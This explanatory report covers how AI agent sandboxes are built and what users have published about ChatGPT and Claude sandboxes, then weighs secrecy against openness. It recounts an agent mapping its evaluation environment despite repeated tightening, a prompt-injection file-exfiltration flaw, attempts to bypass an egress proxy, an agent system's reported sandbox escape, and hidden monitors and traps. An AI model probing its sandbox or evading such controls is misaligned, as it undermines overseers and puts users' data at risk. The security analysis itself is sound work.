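# Publishing the internals of AI agent sandboxes: who benefits, and which norms should apply

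## What is an agent sandbox, and what counts as disclosing its internals?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by running code and using tools. To limit the damage this code can do, AI companies run it inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts what the code can read, change or contact.

Many of these products also let the user run commands in the sandbox, either directly or by asking the agent. Some users have worked out how the sandbox is built and configured (its internals) and published what they found. Most of these write-ups describe a design and report no defect. The rules that security researchers follow when they publish were written for defects, so it is often unclear whether they apply to these write-ups.

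### Why agents need a computer of their own

A language model on its own produces text, which is enough to answer a question. But an agent that fixes software has to open files, edit them, run the tests, read the errors and try again. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* recommends a sandbox when the task involves a whole directory of documents, when the agent needs to run commands or install packages, or when work has to pause for human review and then resume.

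Training agents creates the same need on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and evaluates its agents. One unit of nearly 160 machines serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day. The paper emphasizes that each sandbox must be close enough to a real machine to run ordinary software, including browsers, build tools and package managers, without modification. This matters for disclosure because a sandbox that works well for an agent will also look like a normal computer to a curious user.

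A sandbox protects different things depending on where it runs. When Anthropic's Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service, the sandbox is on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, it protects the company's infrastructure and keeps customers apart from one another. When an agent runs on the user's computer, the main risk is to the user's files. The agent might delete them by mistake, or it might obey instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page or document (an attack called prompt injection).

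*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper about a sandbox for Mac users, distinguishes the boundary between the sandbox and the user's machine from the boundary between the sandbox and the network. The network boundary keeps the agent from sending out data that the user has shared with it and protects outsiders from the agent. Prasakis's example is the 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent system got through a chain of vulnerabilities and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That was a sandbox escape because the agents reached something outside the sandbox that it should have kept from them.

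### How isolation works

The main isolation technologies differ in how they treat the kernel, the core of an operating system. To use the disk or the network, a program must send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, which carries it out. If a sandbox shares its kernel with the machine it runs on (the host), an attacker who finds a bug in that kernel may be able to take over the host.

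An operating-system sandbox is the lightest option. The agent's commands run directly on the host, and the host's kernel enforces rules on them. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works this way on a user's own machine. By default, its commands can write only to the folder the user is working in and cannot reach the network, according to the company's *Agent approvals & security*.

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network connections, but it still uses the host's kernel. Containers start quickly and use few resources. On DeepSeek's platform, a single machine can hold up to 3,200 of them, compared with 800 small virtual machines. But the shared kernel is a security risk. The developers of gVisor, an open-source alternative, describe a workload isolated only by the kernel's own security features as "only one system call away from host compromise."

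gVisor itself is a user-space kernel, meaning a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It intercepts the sandboxed program's system calls and handles them in its own code, which is a fresh reimplementation of Linux in another programming language. It makes only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel, and the two share no code. The approach is in heavy use: Tencent engineers wrote on the gVisor blog in April 2026 that their company runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents.

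A virtual machine goes further and runs its own complete kernel behind a boundary that the processor enforces. Virtual machines used to be slow and resource-intensive. In 2018 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released Firecracker, which makes very small virtual machines, or microVMs, by leaving out almost everything a normal computer has. AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* lists the virtual hardware as a network device, a storage device and a keyboard with one button. A microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds and needs less than 5 MiB of additional memory.

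Some jobs still need full virtual machines. Huang and colleagues use them for tasks that depend on a complete commercial operating system, such as Android, even though they have the highest overhead of any option on their platform.

A separate mechanism, egress control, determines which outside addresses the sandbox may contact, usually through a list of permitted addresses that a proxy enforces. The sandboxing protocol from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats the network as a separate axis of isolation, alongside the host and the tools a model may use. Defaults vary widely, even within one company. The container in which Claude runs code for developers has no internet access, according to Anthropic, while the company's cloud sandboxes for longer-running agents have unrestricted access by default when a developer creates them through the API. OpenAI's internal policy for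 Codex allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Strong isolation also doesn't protect data that the user deliberately puts inside the sandbox. Anthropic warns in its documentation that any setup with network access can still leak whatever the agent can read.

### Hosted and local sandboxes

A sandbox can be hosted on the vendor's servers or run locally on the user's machine. Codex comes in both forms. The cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages, and the command-line version relies on the operating-system sandbox described above.

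The difference matters when somebody finds a flaw, because a vendor can repair a hosted sandbox for everyone at once, perhaps within hours. A local sandbox stays vulnerable until each user installs an update, so early publication leaves more people exposed for longer. Users can also skip a local sandbox more easily. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents largely through his professional network and his university, and he treats the figure as anecdotal.

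Some products fall in between. With Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the company runs the agent, but the agent's commands run on a machine the customer supplies. The customer is then responsible for isolation and egress control, so for disclosure purposes this arrangement is closer to a local sandbox.

### What a user can see from inside

A user can learn a lot about a hosted sandbox without breaking anything, because the product is a working computer. OpenAI describes its hosted sandbox as a Linux workspace with Python, Node.js and command-line tools. Such systems include standard utilities that report the operating system version, available memory, installed software and running processes. The agent needs this information too, for example to check what is already installed before adding a package, so hiding all of it would make the product worse.

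The same goes for anything else the vendor leaves inside. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells developers that code written by an agent can access the files, credentials and network available to its environment, and advises them to keep important keys elsewhere.

The utilities describe the sandbox, though, and not necessarily the machine underneath. gVisor, for example, keeps its own table of processes, which do not exist as such on the host. A user who asks it for the kernel's log gets invented entries that the developers wrote as jokes, such as "Committing treasure map to memory," so publishing that log would not disclose the host's log.

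How much a sandbox reveals about its host depends on the sandboxing technology. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) installed five sandbox products on one server with default settings and ran 28 checks in each, comparing what the sandbox reported with the facts about the host.

| Type of product | Host details leaked, out of 28 checks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVM (three products) | 0, 0 and 1 | Processor model |
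| User-space kernel (gVisor) | 2 | Total memory, machine's product name |
| Container (one product) | 10 | Kernel version, disk serial numbers |

The paper cautions against reading too much into small differences. The single microVM leak came from a setting that the operator can change, whereas the ten container leaks largely follow from sharing a kernel. The tests also covered software that customers install themselves, so the results do not measure how much any vendor's hosted service discloses.

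The more sensitive material is sometimes unrelated to the isolation technology. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw into one of the institute's own sandboxes and asking it to find out as much as it could. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred an employee's full name, recognised the cloud provider and reconstructed part of the internal architecture. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information by other means. It was more persistent than most users would be, but a user can give a commercial agent the same instruction.

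### What stays out of sight

Vendors can keep a lot outside the sandbox. OpenAI separates the "compute," where the agent's commands run, from the "harness," the software around the model that determines which tools to call and when to ask for approval. Sign-in, billing, audit logs and human review can stay with the harness, where a user inside the sandbox cannot see them. But OpenAI notes that developers sometimes put the harness inside the sandbox for convenience when building prototypes, which lets a user see much more.

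Monitoring can also run outside the sandbox. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* describes how gVisor can send a record of a program's actions to a separate process that runs alongside the sandbox but is isolated from it. A user inside would not see that process in the list of running programs. The user also could not read the vendor's internal policies, such as which behaviour triggers an alert or who reviews it. A user may notice that the sandbox blocks a certain address, but cannot tell from this why the vendor chose the rule.

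A user running a local sandbox, by contrast, controls the host and can examine the vendor's software directly. Some internals are already public, such as the default policy for Codex's automatic approval reviewer, which OpenAI keeps in a public repository.

### Five kinds of content

"Publishing the internals" can therefore mean several quite different things. The sections that follow sort what a write-up may contain into five kinds.

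- *Architecture* is the overall design: the isolation technology, the main components and where the boundaries lie. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, summarised which operating-system features confine Codex on Macs and on Linux. Such descriptions age quickly, and OpenAI now names a different default mechanism for Linux.
- *Configuration* covers particular settings and contents, such as software versions and memory limits. Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* gives the operating system as Ubuntu 24.04, with up to 8 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space. A user who writes as Oikon has published specifications of the sandbox behind the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.
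- *Business information* concerns the company more than the sandbox: its staff, customers, research or unreleased products. In AISI's experiment, the agent found a list of over a thousand model names and used it to reconstruct a chronology of the institute's research themes.
- A *flaw* is a defect that lets someone cross a boundary the sandbox was meant to enforce. Outsiders reported one in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in which a malicious document could cause the agent to send the user's files to an attacker through an address that the egress rules permitted. Anthropic has fixed it.
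- A *working exploit* is a finished means of using a flaw, which another person could run as it stands. In the Cowork case that would be the malicious document itself. The description in the previous entry is not an exploit, because nobody could carry out the attack with it.

One write-up can contain several of these, and the line between configuration and a flaw is not always obvious. It depends on what the vendor intended. OpenAI, for example, states that an agent's code can read one of the keys in a sandbox that a developer connects to its service, and it has limited that key so that it can only connect environments. Reporting that the key is readable discloses configuration. If the key turned out to open a customer's account, that would be a flaw. (Printing the key itself would be a bad idea in either case.)

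In security practice, *coordinated disclosure* means telling the vendor about a flaw first and publishing after a fix or an agreed date. A *bug bounty* is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws under stated rules. *Safe harbor* is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow stated rules. *Red teaming* means testing a system by trying to make it fail as an adversary would, and it is informal when nobody commissioned it. A user who only lists what a sandbox contains is not red teaming in this sense, because they are not trying to make anything fail.

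## What have users published about vendors' sandboxes, and how did the vendors respond?

Users began publishing the internals of AI sandboxes in 2023, soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a way to run code. The main cases so far involve ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's position has stayed roughly the same, that users are free to look around inside the sandbox because it holds nothing secret. Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered any of the Claude write-ups in public.

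### ChatGPT's code interpreter, 2023

In spring 2023, some ChatGPT users had access to code interpreter, a new feature that let GPT-4 write Python code and run it in a sandbox on a server. One of them explored it for about 20 hours and published the results in *Jailbreaking GPT-4′s code interpreter* (2023) on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have a strong interest in AI risk. The author claimed to know little about security and relied heavily on advice from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

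The author asked GPT-4 which rules applied in the sandbox and then tried to break them. GPT-4 answered that it could read and change files only in two folders, but it could read almost any file on the system and write outside those folders. It answered that nothing carried over between conversations, but a file the author saved in one conversation was still there in another. It also described resource limits, and the author wrote more than 80 GB of files within minutes.

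Along the way, the author learned details of the sandbox's hardware and how OpenAI assigned network addresses, which allowed a rough estimate of how many sandboxes the company could run at once. A folder with "internal" in its name held files showing how the sandbox handled requests from the rest of the service. Nearly all of this is architecture and configuration, though the capacity estimate is business information. But the author called several findings vulnerabilities and concluded that OpenAI's security would not stop "a moderately determined red-teamer."

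The author contacted OpenAI in mid-May, before publishing, and doesn't mention a reply but says that most of the behaviour seemed unchanged. However, OpenAI had left a README file in the sandbox explaining that "it's expected that you can see and modify files on this system."

A commenter who said they had helped build the feature gave a fuller answer. According to this developer, OpenAI never intended the Python interpreter or the model to act as a security boundary. The sandbox, including the code OpenAI used to run the service, contained "nothing private or sensitive." Some of the rules GPT-4 recited were meant to stop it from breaking its own machine, and others were unwanted behaviour that OpenAI was trying to remove. Separate limits, such as the lack of internet access, protected other people, and some controls were not visible from inside the sandbox. The developer compared the sandbox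 to a virtual machine rented from AWS, where no customer would be surprised to see the system's files.

The developer agreed that it was "a bit surprising" for files to carry over between conversations, but saw no effect on security, because OpenAI gave each user a single sandbox and the overlap was only between that user's own conversations. The author had never noticed two users on the same machine. That would have been a flaw, since a sandbox on a vendor's servers has to keep customers apart. The carried-over files only contradicted GPT-4's description of the product, which is a much weaker complaint.

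Most of the other commenters sided with the developer. One saw nothing that a customer couldn't do on any rented cloud machine. Another argued that planning for users to take over the sandbox was a sign of good security thinking. A critic who had accused OpenAI of lacking that kind of thinking later called that judgement premature. One commenter had sent a similar finding to OpenAI's bug bounty programme and been told it was not a bug.

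The post also shows a problem with relying on a model's description of its sandbox. The author never saw the instructions OpenAI had given GPT-4, and expected it to have invented at least a third of the "rules". Ivers made a bigger mistake in *Did GPT-4 Code Interpreter Escape From Its Sandbox?*, reporting an apparent escape but withdrawing the claim after discussing it with Willison. GPT-4 had guessed from the names of his uploaded files that they matched documents in its training data, and had made up the connection. The output of a program that runs in the sandbox is better evidence than the model's description.

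In *Hijacked the OpenAI Assistant Code Interpreter Successfully?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted a list of files from the sandbox and asked whether it raised any security concerns. A regular member replied that OpenAI was aware and that nobody could do any damage in a sandbox. Nothing in the thread suggests that this member worked for OpenAI, so the reply wasn't an official answer. The member added that the forum often got the same questions, and other participants had already joked that the user should read the README.

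### A bounty claim that fell outside the rules, 2024

The next detailed account came from a professional security researcher, Marco Figueroa (2024), who wrote *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell* for 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI. In May 2024 he asked ChatGPT to improve some code and got an error about a missing directory, which made him wonder where the code was running. He asked ChatGPT to list the files, and it did. He went on to find a Debian Linux system with a folder of OpenAI's internal files, where he could upload, run and move files of his own.

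This was again mostly configuration. Figueroa gave ChatGPT instructions in his own conversation, and it followed them. The title mentions prompt injection, although no attacker had hidden instructions anywhere.

Two of Figueroa's findings affected other people more directly. When he shared a conversation, someone using a different account could access a file in it. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a customer sets up with their own instructions and documents, and its users could extract both. The customer may have assumed that nobody else would see the documents. Figueroa asked how many people were unknowingly exposing sensitive information this way.

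He thought he had enough for a reward, but then read on OpenAI's bounty page, where the top payment was $20,000, that running code in the sandbox was an intended feature and out of scope. To qualify, he would have had to show that he had escaped the sandbox. OpenAI explained that researchers who see a kernel version from 2016 are still inside. A commenter on the LessWrong post had listed a kernel with a 2016 date among the sandbox's specifications, as a curiosity. OpenAI was now publishing the same sort of detail to prevent mistaken reports.

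According to Figueroa, 0DIN never publishes a vulnerability submission without reporting it to the company concerned and getting written consent. He doesn't mention sending OpenAI a report about the sandbox, and he may have seen no need for one, since the rules already classed this behaviour as a feature. He interprets OpenAI's position as a deliberate policy of transparency. The rule he quotes is about running code. It settles whether a user may explore the sandbox, but much less clearly whether a stranger should be able to download a customer's documents.

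Willison (2024) published *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* on the same day as Figueroa's post. After reading an investigation of the sandbox, he noticed that OpenAI's bounty rules, which explain what not to report, described code interpreter better than the official documentation did. People who wanted to know how the product worked were learning it from those rules.

### Undocumented features in ChatGPT, 2026

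Documentation was still the main complaint fourteen months later. Willison, a developer who blogs about language models, was asking ChatGPT about air quality in Los Angeles when its visible reasoning mentioned a download tool he had never heard of. He investigated and published his findings in January 2026 in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*.

ChatGPT could now run Bash, the standard command language on Linux, and code in ten more programming languages. It could also install software packages and download files from the web. These features worked in a free account too, so they were not limited to a few preview testers. Willison could not find an official description of them.

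Willison asked ChatGPT to explore its sandbox and work out why it could install packages from the internet when it could not contact the internet. The settings ChatGPT found pointed to an internal OpenAI server that passes on packages from the public collections. This server acts as a proxy for egress control, so the sandbox needs to contact only that server. Willison published the settings, including the names of internal servers, with the password shown as asterisks.

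The settings also referred to package collections for Rust and Docker, neither of which was installed, and he wondered whether OpenAI was planning to add them. Configuration can therefore reveal business information, because an unused setting may hint at a future product, though the hint here was small.

Willison also tested whether an attacker could use the download tool to send a user's private data to an outside address. The tool rejected addresses that had not already come up in the conversation, and when he tried to pass on part of the conversation by another route, a filter blocked him. He concluded that the design was probably safe but wanted an experienced security researcher to attack it harder. A short test by one person can't rule out a flaw, but most of these write-ups report less testing than this.

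He doesn't mention contacting OpenAI before publishing. All of the features were already live, so the company had little to fix first. He asked OpenAI for release notes, proper documentation and a name for the feature, which he called "ChatGPT Containers" in the meantime. No OpenAI reply to the post has turned up. OpenAI's developer guide now lists the tools in its hosted sandbox, but it covers a separate product, and no evidence links it to his request.

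### Claude Code on the web

In October 2025, Anthropic launched the web version of Claude Code, which runs in a hosted sandbox. As far as Willison could tell at the time, it was the existing command-line product inside a container, and users could choose how much of the internet it could reach.

A day after the launch, a blogger with an email address at Seoul National University published *Peeking Inside Claude Code on the Web's Sandbox* (2025). The blogger wanted to know what kind of sandbox separated a prompt injection from the rest of Anthropic's systems, and found several layers. The outermost was a virtual machine in Google's cloud. Inside it, a container ran on gVisor, a user-space kernel, and a program called process_api started and supervised everything else in the container. Traffic could leave only through a proxy that required authentication.

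The author reported no flaw, described the sandbox as notably resilient, and estimated that an escape would probably need a defect in gVisor or in process_api. Claude's helpfulness surprised the author, who had expected to need a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions). Claude ran the inspection commands on request and summarised the results. It also helped the author set up a remote connection for typing commands directly, which goes further than listing files because it opens a channel the product doesn't offer. The author later decided the connection had been unnecessary.

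The author doesn't mention telling Anthropic, and no reply from the company has surfaced.

Five months later, another user, AprilNEA (2026), examined the same product and described something quite different in *Anthropic's Hidden Vercel Competitor "Antspace"*. AprilNEA found that Claude Code on the web was running in Firecracker, the microVM software from AWS. AprilNEA's team is a potential competitor to Anthropic, which AprilNEA discloses in the first lines of the post. The team is building ArcBox, a platform similar to Railway and E2B, which sell hosting for applications and sandboxes for agents.

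AprilNEA used only standard Linux tools in an ordinary Claude Code session, with "no exploits, no privilege escalation, no network attacks." This was reverse engineering, because some of these tools trace what a running program is doing or recover information from a compiled one. It was easier than usual because Anthropic had left in debugging labels, which companies often strip out before release.

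The post is by far the most detailed description of a Claude sandbox's design. It explains, for example, how a session starts quickly. Anthropic boots a virtual machine once, freezes it and saves a copy. When a user opens a session, the system resumes the copy, attaches a disk for that session and corrects the clock, which would otherwise show the time of the freeze. In AprilNEA's session, the machine had been frozen for about 48 hours.

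Waking many copies of one machine creates a security problem because the copies could all generate the same "random" numbers, and encryption depends on those numbers being unpredictable. The kernel log showed that the system resets the random number generator each time a copy wakes. AprilNEA also listed other protections, including erasing memory when a program releases it and removing secrets from configuration files after use. These details reassure readers that Anthropic had thought about the problem, and also show how it solved it.

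AprilNEA also found business information: signs of an application hosting platform called Antspace that Anthropic had not announced. It would compete with companies such as Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, and perhaps with ArcBox. When a user called anurag posted the article on the discussion site Hacker News, it drew one comment in the first hour. The commenter thought the platform "would kill a few hot startups" and did not mention security.

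AprilNEA dated the post 18 March 2026, and the session it documents started at 14:24 UTC that day, so Anthropic had only hours of advance notice of those details, if any. Web and news searches turn up no response from the company, and the post is still online.

In April, *Leaked screenshots reveal Anthropic's secret full-stack app builder* (Gülen, 2026) described unconfirmed screenshots of a tool in Claude that could build an application and put it online with one click. Such a tool would need somewhere to host the applications, which could be Antspace, but the article doesn't mention Antspace, so the connection is a guess.

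Anthropic's silence contrasts with its response to a different disclosure two weeks later. At the end of March, it accidentally released about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code, including dozens of features that looked finished but had not shipped. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the company quickly issued a statement blaming human error in packaging and denying a security breach. The article also mentions an earlier takedown notice from Anthropic after outside developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code, so the company does sometimes object to this kind of work. It is not known whether Anthropic minded AprilNEA's post.

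### Did the design change between the two accounts?

The two descriptions of Claude Code on the web can't both be true of the same sandbox. Either Anthropic changed the design between October 2025 and March 2026, or it was running more than one design, or at least one description is wrong.

Neither author is likely to have misidentified the sandbox. The October author saw gVisor named in the kernel log and found a type of file system that gVisor commonly uses. AprilNEA saw identifiers hardcoded in Firecracker's source, and the log showed an ordinary Linux kernel, version 6.18.5, starting up. If gVisor had still been running between AprilNEA and that kernel, the log would have contained gVisor's made-up messages instead.

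The possibility that both designs existed at once is harder to rule out. A company may move users over gradually or send different customers to different systems, and each author described only their own sessions. A security firm found gVisor in another Claude product in April 2026, so Anthropic certainly used both technologies in the same period. The supervisor, process_api, appears in all three accounts, so it works with either kind of isolation, which would make switching easier.

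The most likely explanation is still that Anthropic replaced gVisor with Firecracker for this product during those five months. Without a statement from the company, two snapshots aren't enough to establish when it made the change or whether it moved every user.

If so, the most important fact in the October write-up, the isolation technology, went out of date in less than half a year. Someone relying on that post to assess the product in April would have been considering defects in the wrong software. Other details lasted longer. The supervisor remained after the isolation technology changed, and in ChatGPT the 2016 kernel date was still a usable marker in November 2024. A published description of a hosted sandbox is therefore best read as an observation made on a particular date. Its age doesn't show which parts are out of date, so the reader has to check again from inside the sandbox.

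### Claude Cowork

On a Mac, Claude Cowork's sandbox runs locally, and some users have taken apart the application itself.

*Reversing Claude CoWork* (2026) traces how the Cowork application starts a Linux virtual machine, exchanges messages with it and gives it access to folders. Its author had heard that Cowork ran a Linux virtual machine and unpacked the application to see how, while practising the analysis of programs written in Swift, Apple's programming language. By default the virtual machine gets 8 GB of memory and up to four processors. All sessions share one virtual machine, and each runs as a separate process inside it. The application has to ask for a separate permission before the agent can delete anything in a shared folder.

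This material describes architecture and configuration, and was written as a learning exercise. Some of it is useful to customers. For example, a user deciding whether to give Cowork access to a folder might well want to know that permission to edit files does not include permission to delete them.

The author started in late January 2026 and warned that the analysis might already be inaccurate because Anthropic updates Claude so often. Partway through, the author discovered that other people had already used Claude to work out many of the same functions. Anthropic was unlikely to keep this design private for long while its own product was helping customers reverse-engineer the application. There is no sign of a response from the company.

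### Claude Managed Agents

The most thorough security review in this group came from Pluto Security (2026), a firm that had earlier published an analysis of Cowork. In April 2026 it examined Claude Managed Agents, a service in which developers define an agent and Anthropic runs it in the cloud. Pluto explored the sandbox, as the other authors did, and also did some red teaming.

The protections held up in Pluto's tests. Pluto tried to bypass the proxy that controls outgoing traffic, but other controls blocked every direct connection. When it took the pass that one sandbox uses to identify itself to the proxy and tried it from another sandbox, the proxy rejected it. Pluto also failed to reach a cloud service that can reveal information about the machine underneath. It praised one design choice in particular. Passwords and keys that a developer stores in Anthropic's vault never enter the sandbox,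 so even an agent under an attacker's control can't steal them.

Pluto's criticisms were about configuration. A developer who uses the standard example gets an agent with all eight built-in tools switched on, unrestricted internet access and no human approval for any action. Anthropic's documentation had no page devoted to security, though several pages contained relevant warnings. Any program in the sandbox could read the pass for the proxy. The pass included the list of permitted addresses, so an attacker who had taken over the agent could find out where to send data.

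The finding closest to a flaw was that the list of permitted addresses included some that the service's settings did not show to the developer. Pluto set up a sandbox that was supposed to reach only one address, but the pass listed seven. Anthropic had added the other six for its own operations, such as error reporting, and one of them was a test server.

Whether this counts as a flaw depends on whether it is judged against the boundary Anthropic intended or the one the customer requested. Anthropic presumably added the addresses on purpose, and Pluto accepted that the platform needs most of them, so nobody crossed a boundary that Anthropic meant to enforce. But the customer had asked for a narrower boundary and couldn't have known that the real one was wider. A company that has to certify where its data can go would want to be told. Pluto classified the finding as "noteworthy" rather than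 as a vulnerability, which seems right.

Pluto wrote that it had disclosed its findings to Anthropic, but quoted no reply. The API's network default is still permissive. The memory limit may have changed, since Pluto reported 16 GB and Anthropic's reference page for its cloud sandboxes now gives a maximum of 8 GB, but the two figures might measure different things.

Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private beta in November that lets customers run their agents in their own cloud or on their own premises. Pluto's description of the hosted sandbox would not necessarily apply to those environments.

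### Few of the write-ups report a flaw

| Write-up | Product | Main content | Vendor told first? | Vendor's public answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jailbreaking GPT-4′s code interpreter*, 2023 | ChatGPT | Architecture, configuration | Yes | Intended, according to a commenter who had worked on it |
| Figueroa, 2024 | ChatGPT | Configuration, customers' documents | Not mentioned | Bounty rules already called it a feature |
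| *Peeking Inside Claude Code on the Web's Sandbox*, 2025 | Claude Code on the web | Architecture, configuration | Not mentioned | None found |
| Willison, 2026 | ChatGPT | Configuration, hints of new features | Not mentioned | None found |
| *Reversing Claude CoWork*, 2026 | Claude Cowork | Architecture, configuration | Unclear | None found |
| AprilNEA, 2026 | Claude Code on the web | Architecture, configuration, business information | Unclear | None found |
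| Pluto Security, 2026 | Claude Managed Agents | Architecture, configuration | Yes | None found |

All of these write-ups include configuration details, and most also explain the architecture. No vendor acknowledged a flaw in any of them. The disputed cases are the files that persisted between one user's conversations, the documents that strangers could download from custom GPTs, and the six extra addresses. In each, the product did something a customer might not expect, but nobody escaped the sandbox.

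The published record probably understates how often people find real flaws. Someone who finds a way out of a sandbox has good reasons to report it privately, including a possible reward, and may have to stay quiet until the vendor has fixed it. Minor findings, such as which version of Linux is running, earn no reward and can be published immediately. Figueroa, for example, was ready to file a report, but learned that his findings did not qualify and published a blog post about them instead.

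## Does keeping the design secret make a sandbox safer?

Keeping a sandbox's design secret can slow attackers, but it also keeps outsiders from reviewing the design. Which effect is larger depends on how easily attackers can learn the design anyway, who would find flaws if it were public, and how quickly fixes reach users. Secrecy would have protected little of what users have published so far, because anyone with an account could find most of it with ordinary commands. It gives more protection to monitoring rules and to flaws the vendor has not yet fixed.

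### What Kerckhoffs and Shannon claimed

The usual argument against secrecy comes from military cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher for use by an army in the field must not depend on the secrecy of its design, and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle. The security researcher Ross Anderson restates it in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, saying that if opponents know the design, the only way to keep them out is to deny them the key, which users can change.

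Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a similar assumption in a 1949 paper on the mathematics of secrecy. People usually quote it as "the enemy knows the system." In Shannon's model, the enemy knows every way the sender might encipher a message and how likely the sender is to choose each key, but not which key the sender chose. He defended the assumption as pessimistic and therefore safe. He also thought it realistic in the long run, because people should expect an enemy to work out their system eventually.

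Neither of them told designers to publish. A secret cipher meets Kerckhoffs's requirement if it would remain secure after disclosure. Both versions require keys and passwords to stay secret. Neither rules out that an unfamiliar design might delay an attacker, but it is a mistake to build a system that is safe only while the delay lasts.

Some of the vendors' choices already fit the principle. For example, an attacker who knew the whole design of Anthropic's sandbox would still not have the passwords and keys in its vault.

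But a good cipher's security rests on one small secret, the key, which users can replace. A sandbox is a large body of software that fails if any of several components has the wrong kind of bug, and no key protects against that. So under Kerckhoffs's principle, vendors should design as if attackers know everything, but the principle doesn't settle whether publishing a particular design makes an attack more likely.

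### When disclosure helps attackers and when it helps defenders

Peter Swire, a law professor and the Clinton administration's former chief counselor for privacy, tried to answer the more general question of whether secrecy improves security. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), the message announcing his model, he concluded that the programmers' slogan, "no security through obscurity", and the military's, "loose lips sink ships", are both often wrong.

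According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Open source | Public domain |
| Helps attackers a lot | Information sharing | Military |

Swire uses a pit covered with leaves to explain why computers differ from military bases. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), he points out that such a pit works well against the first trespasser but badly against one who has seen it before or heard about it from a friend, unless the owner keeps digging new pits in different places.

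The usefulness of secrecy depends on five variables: how well the hidden defence works against a first attack, how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, how well they communicate with each other, and how easily the defender can change the defence between attacks. Secrecy is most useful when every attack resembles a first attack.

### Swire's variables in a hosted sandbox

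The main barrier around a hosted sandbox, such as a microVM, is about as strong against someone who knows it is there as against someone who doesn't. Hidden traps, however, depend on secrecy. For example, a vendor could leave a fake password in the sandbox and set an alert for anyone who tries to use it. That would work well on the first intruder, but it would stop working once somebody described it publicly.

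The number of attacks is potentially very high because sessions are cheap. Willison found that even a free ChatGPT account came with a working sandbox. However, the security researcher Dave Aitel complained in *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004) that Swire was using "attack" to mean both looking for flaws in a program and attacking somebody else's live system. Researchers usually look for flaws in their own copy of a program, which they can reset as often as they like. Aitel named web applications as one of the few cases in which they have to study a program on a machine they don't control.

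Attackers can study only some parts of a hosted sandbox in private. Anyone can install gVisor or Firecracker at home and study it for months without the vendor noticing. The vendor's internal servers run only on its own systems, so an attacker has to test them live, where the vendor may be watching. Keeping the design of those servers secret is therefore more useful, because the attacker can't practice on a copy first.

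Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that the amount attackers learn is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment that it is often hard to estimate. For hosted sandboxes, the published write-ups suggest that vendors should guess high. One blogger worked out the main layers of Claude Code on the web a day after its launch, and AISI's agent kept recovering the same facts after the institute had tried to hide them.

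A public write-up mainly affects how attackers share knowledge, because it passes what one person has learned to everybody else. The effect may be smaller than it sounds. Swire interviewed network security experts in 2001 and found that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were following a script they did not understand, so they gave up when one step failed.

That is less reassuring now, because an AI agent can often work out why a step failed and try something else. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite an AISI study in which models' ability to carry out multi-step cyberattacks rose with the amount of computation they used, without plateauing.

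Publication also gives attackers little help if they already have the information. Shostack compared the flow of knowledge about flaws to three markets: a public one, a restricted one for official sharing, and an underground one. He thought it was hard to know how well the underground market works, but suggested that attackers may need only enough information to get started. Swire replied that, if so, there is less reason to avoid disclosure.

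Hosted and local sandboxes differ most in the last variable, the ability to change the defence. Anthropic, for example, probably replaced the isolation technology in Claude Code on the web within five months. Swire suggested going further and varying defences at random, so that what an attacker learned would be useless a day later. The ability to change a design makes secrecy more valuable, because the vendor can restore it after a leak. It also makes a leak less harmful, because the published description becomes outdated. The developer of a local sandbox has much less control over whether secrecy can be restored or how soon a leaked description becomes outdated.

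The other side of Swire's table covers the benefits to defenders. Disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers, and nobody can order them to install a fix. That describes the companies and individuals who run gVisor or Firecracker on their own machines. A hosted service has one main defender, the vendor, and outsiders can report problems to it privately. The vendor's customers are also defenders, because they decide what data to put in the sandbox, but they can't repair the sandbox itself.

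In *Security & Obscurity* (2004), Swire argued that the number of attacks and the communication among attackers "tilt heavily toward openness" on computer networks. This seems right for the parts of a hosted sandbox that a user can inspect. The parts that only the vendor can see or repair are closer to his military case, in which secrecy helps the defender.

### Why open and closed systems might be equally secure

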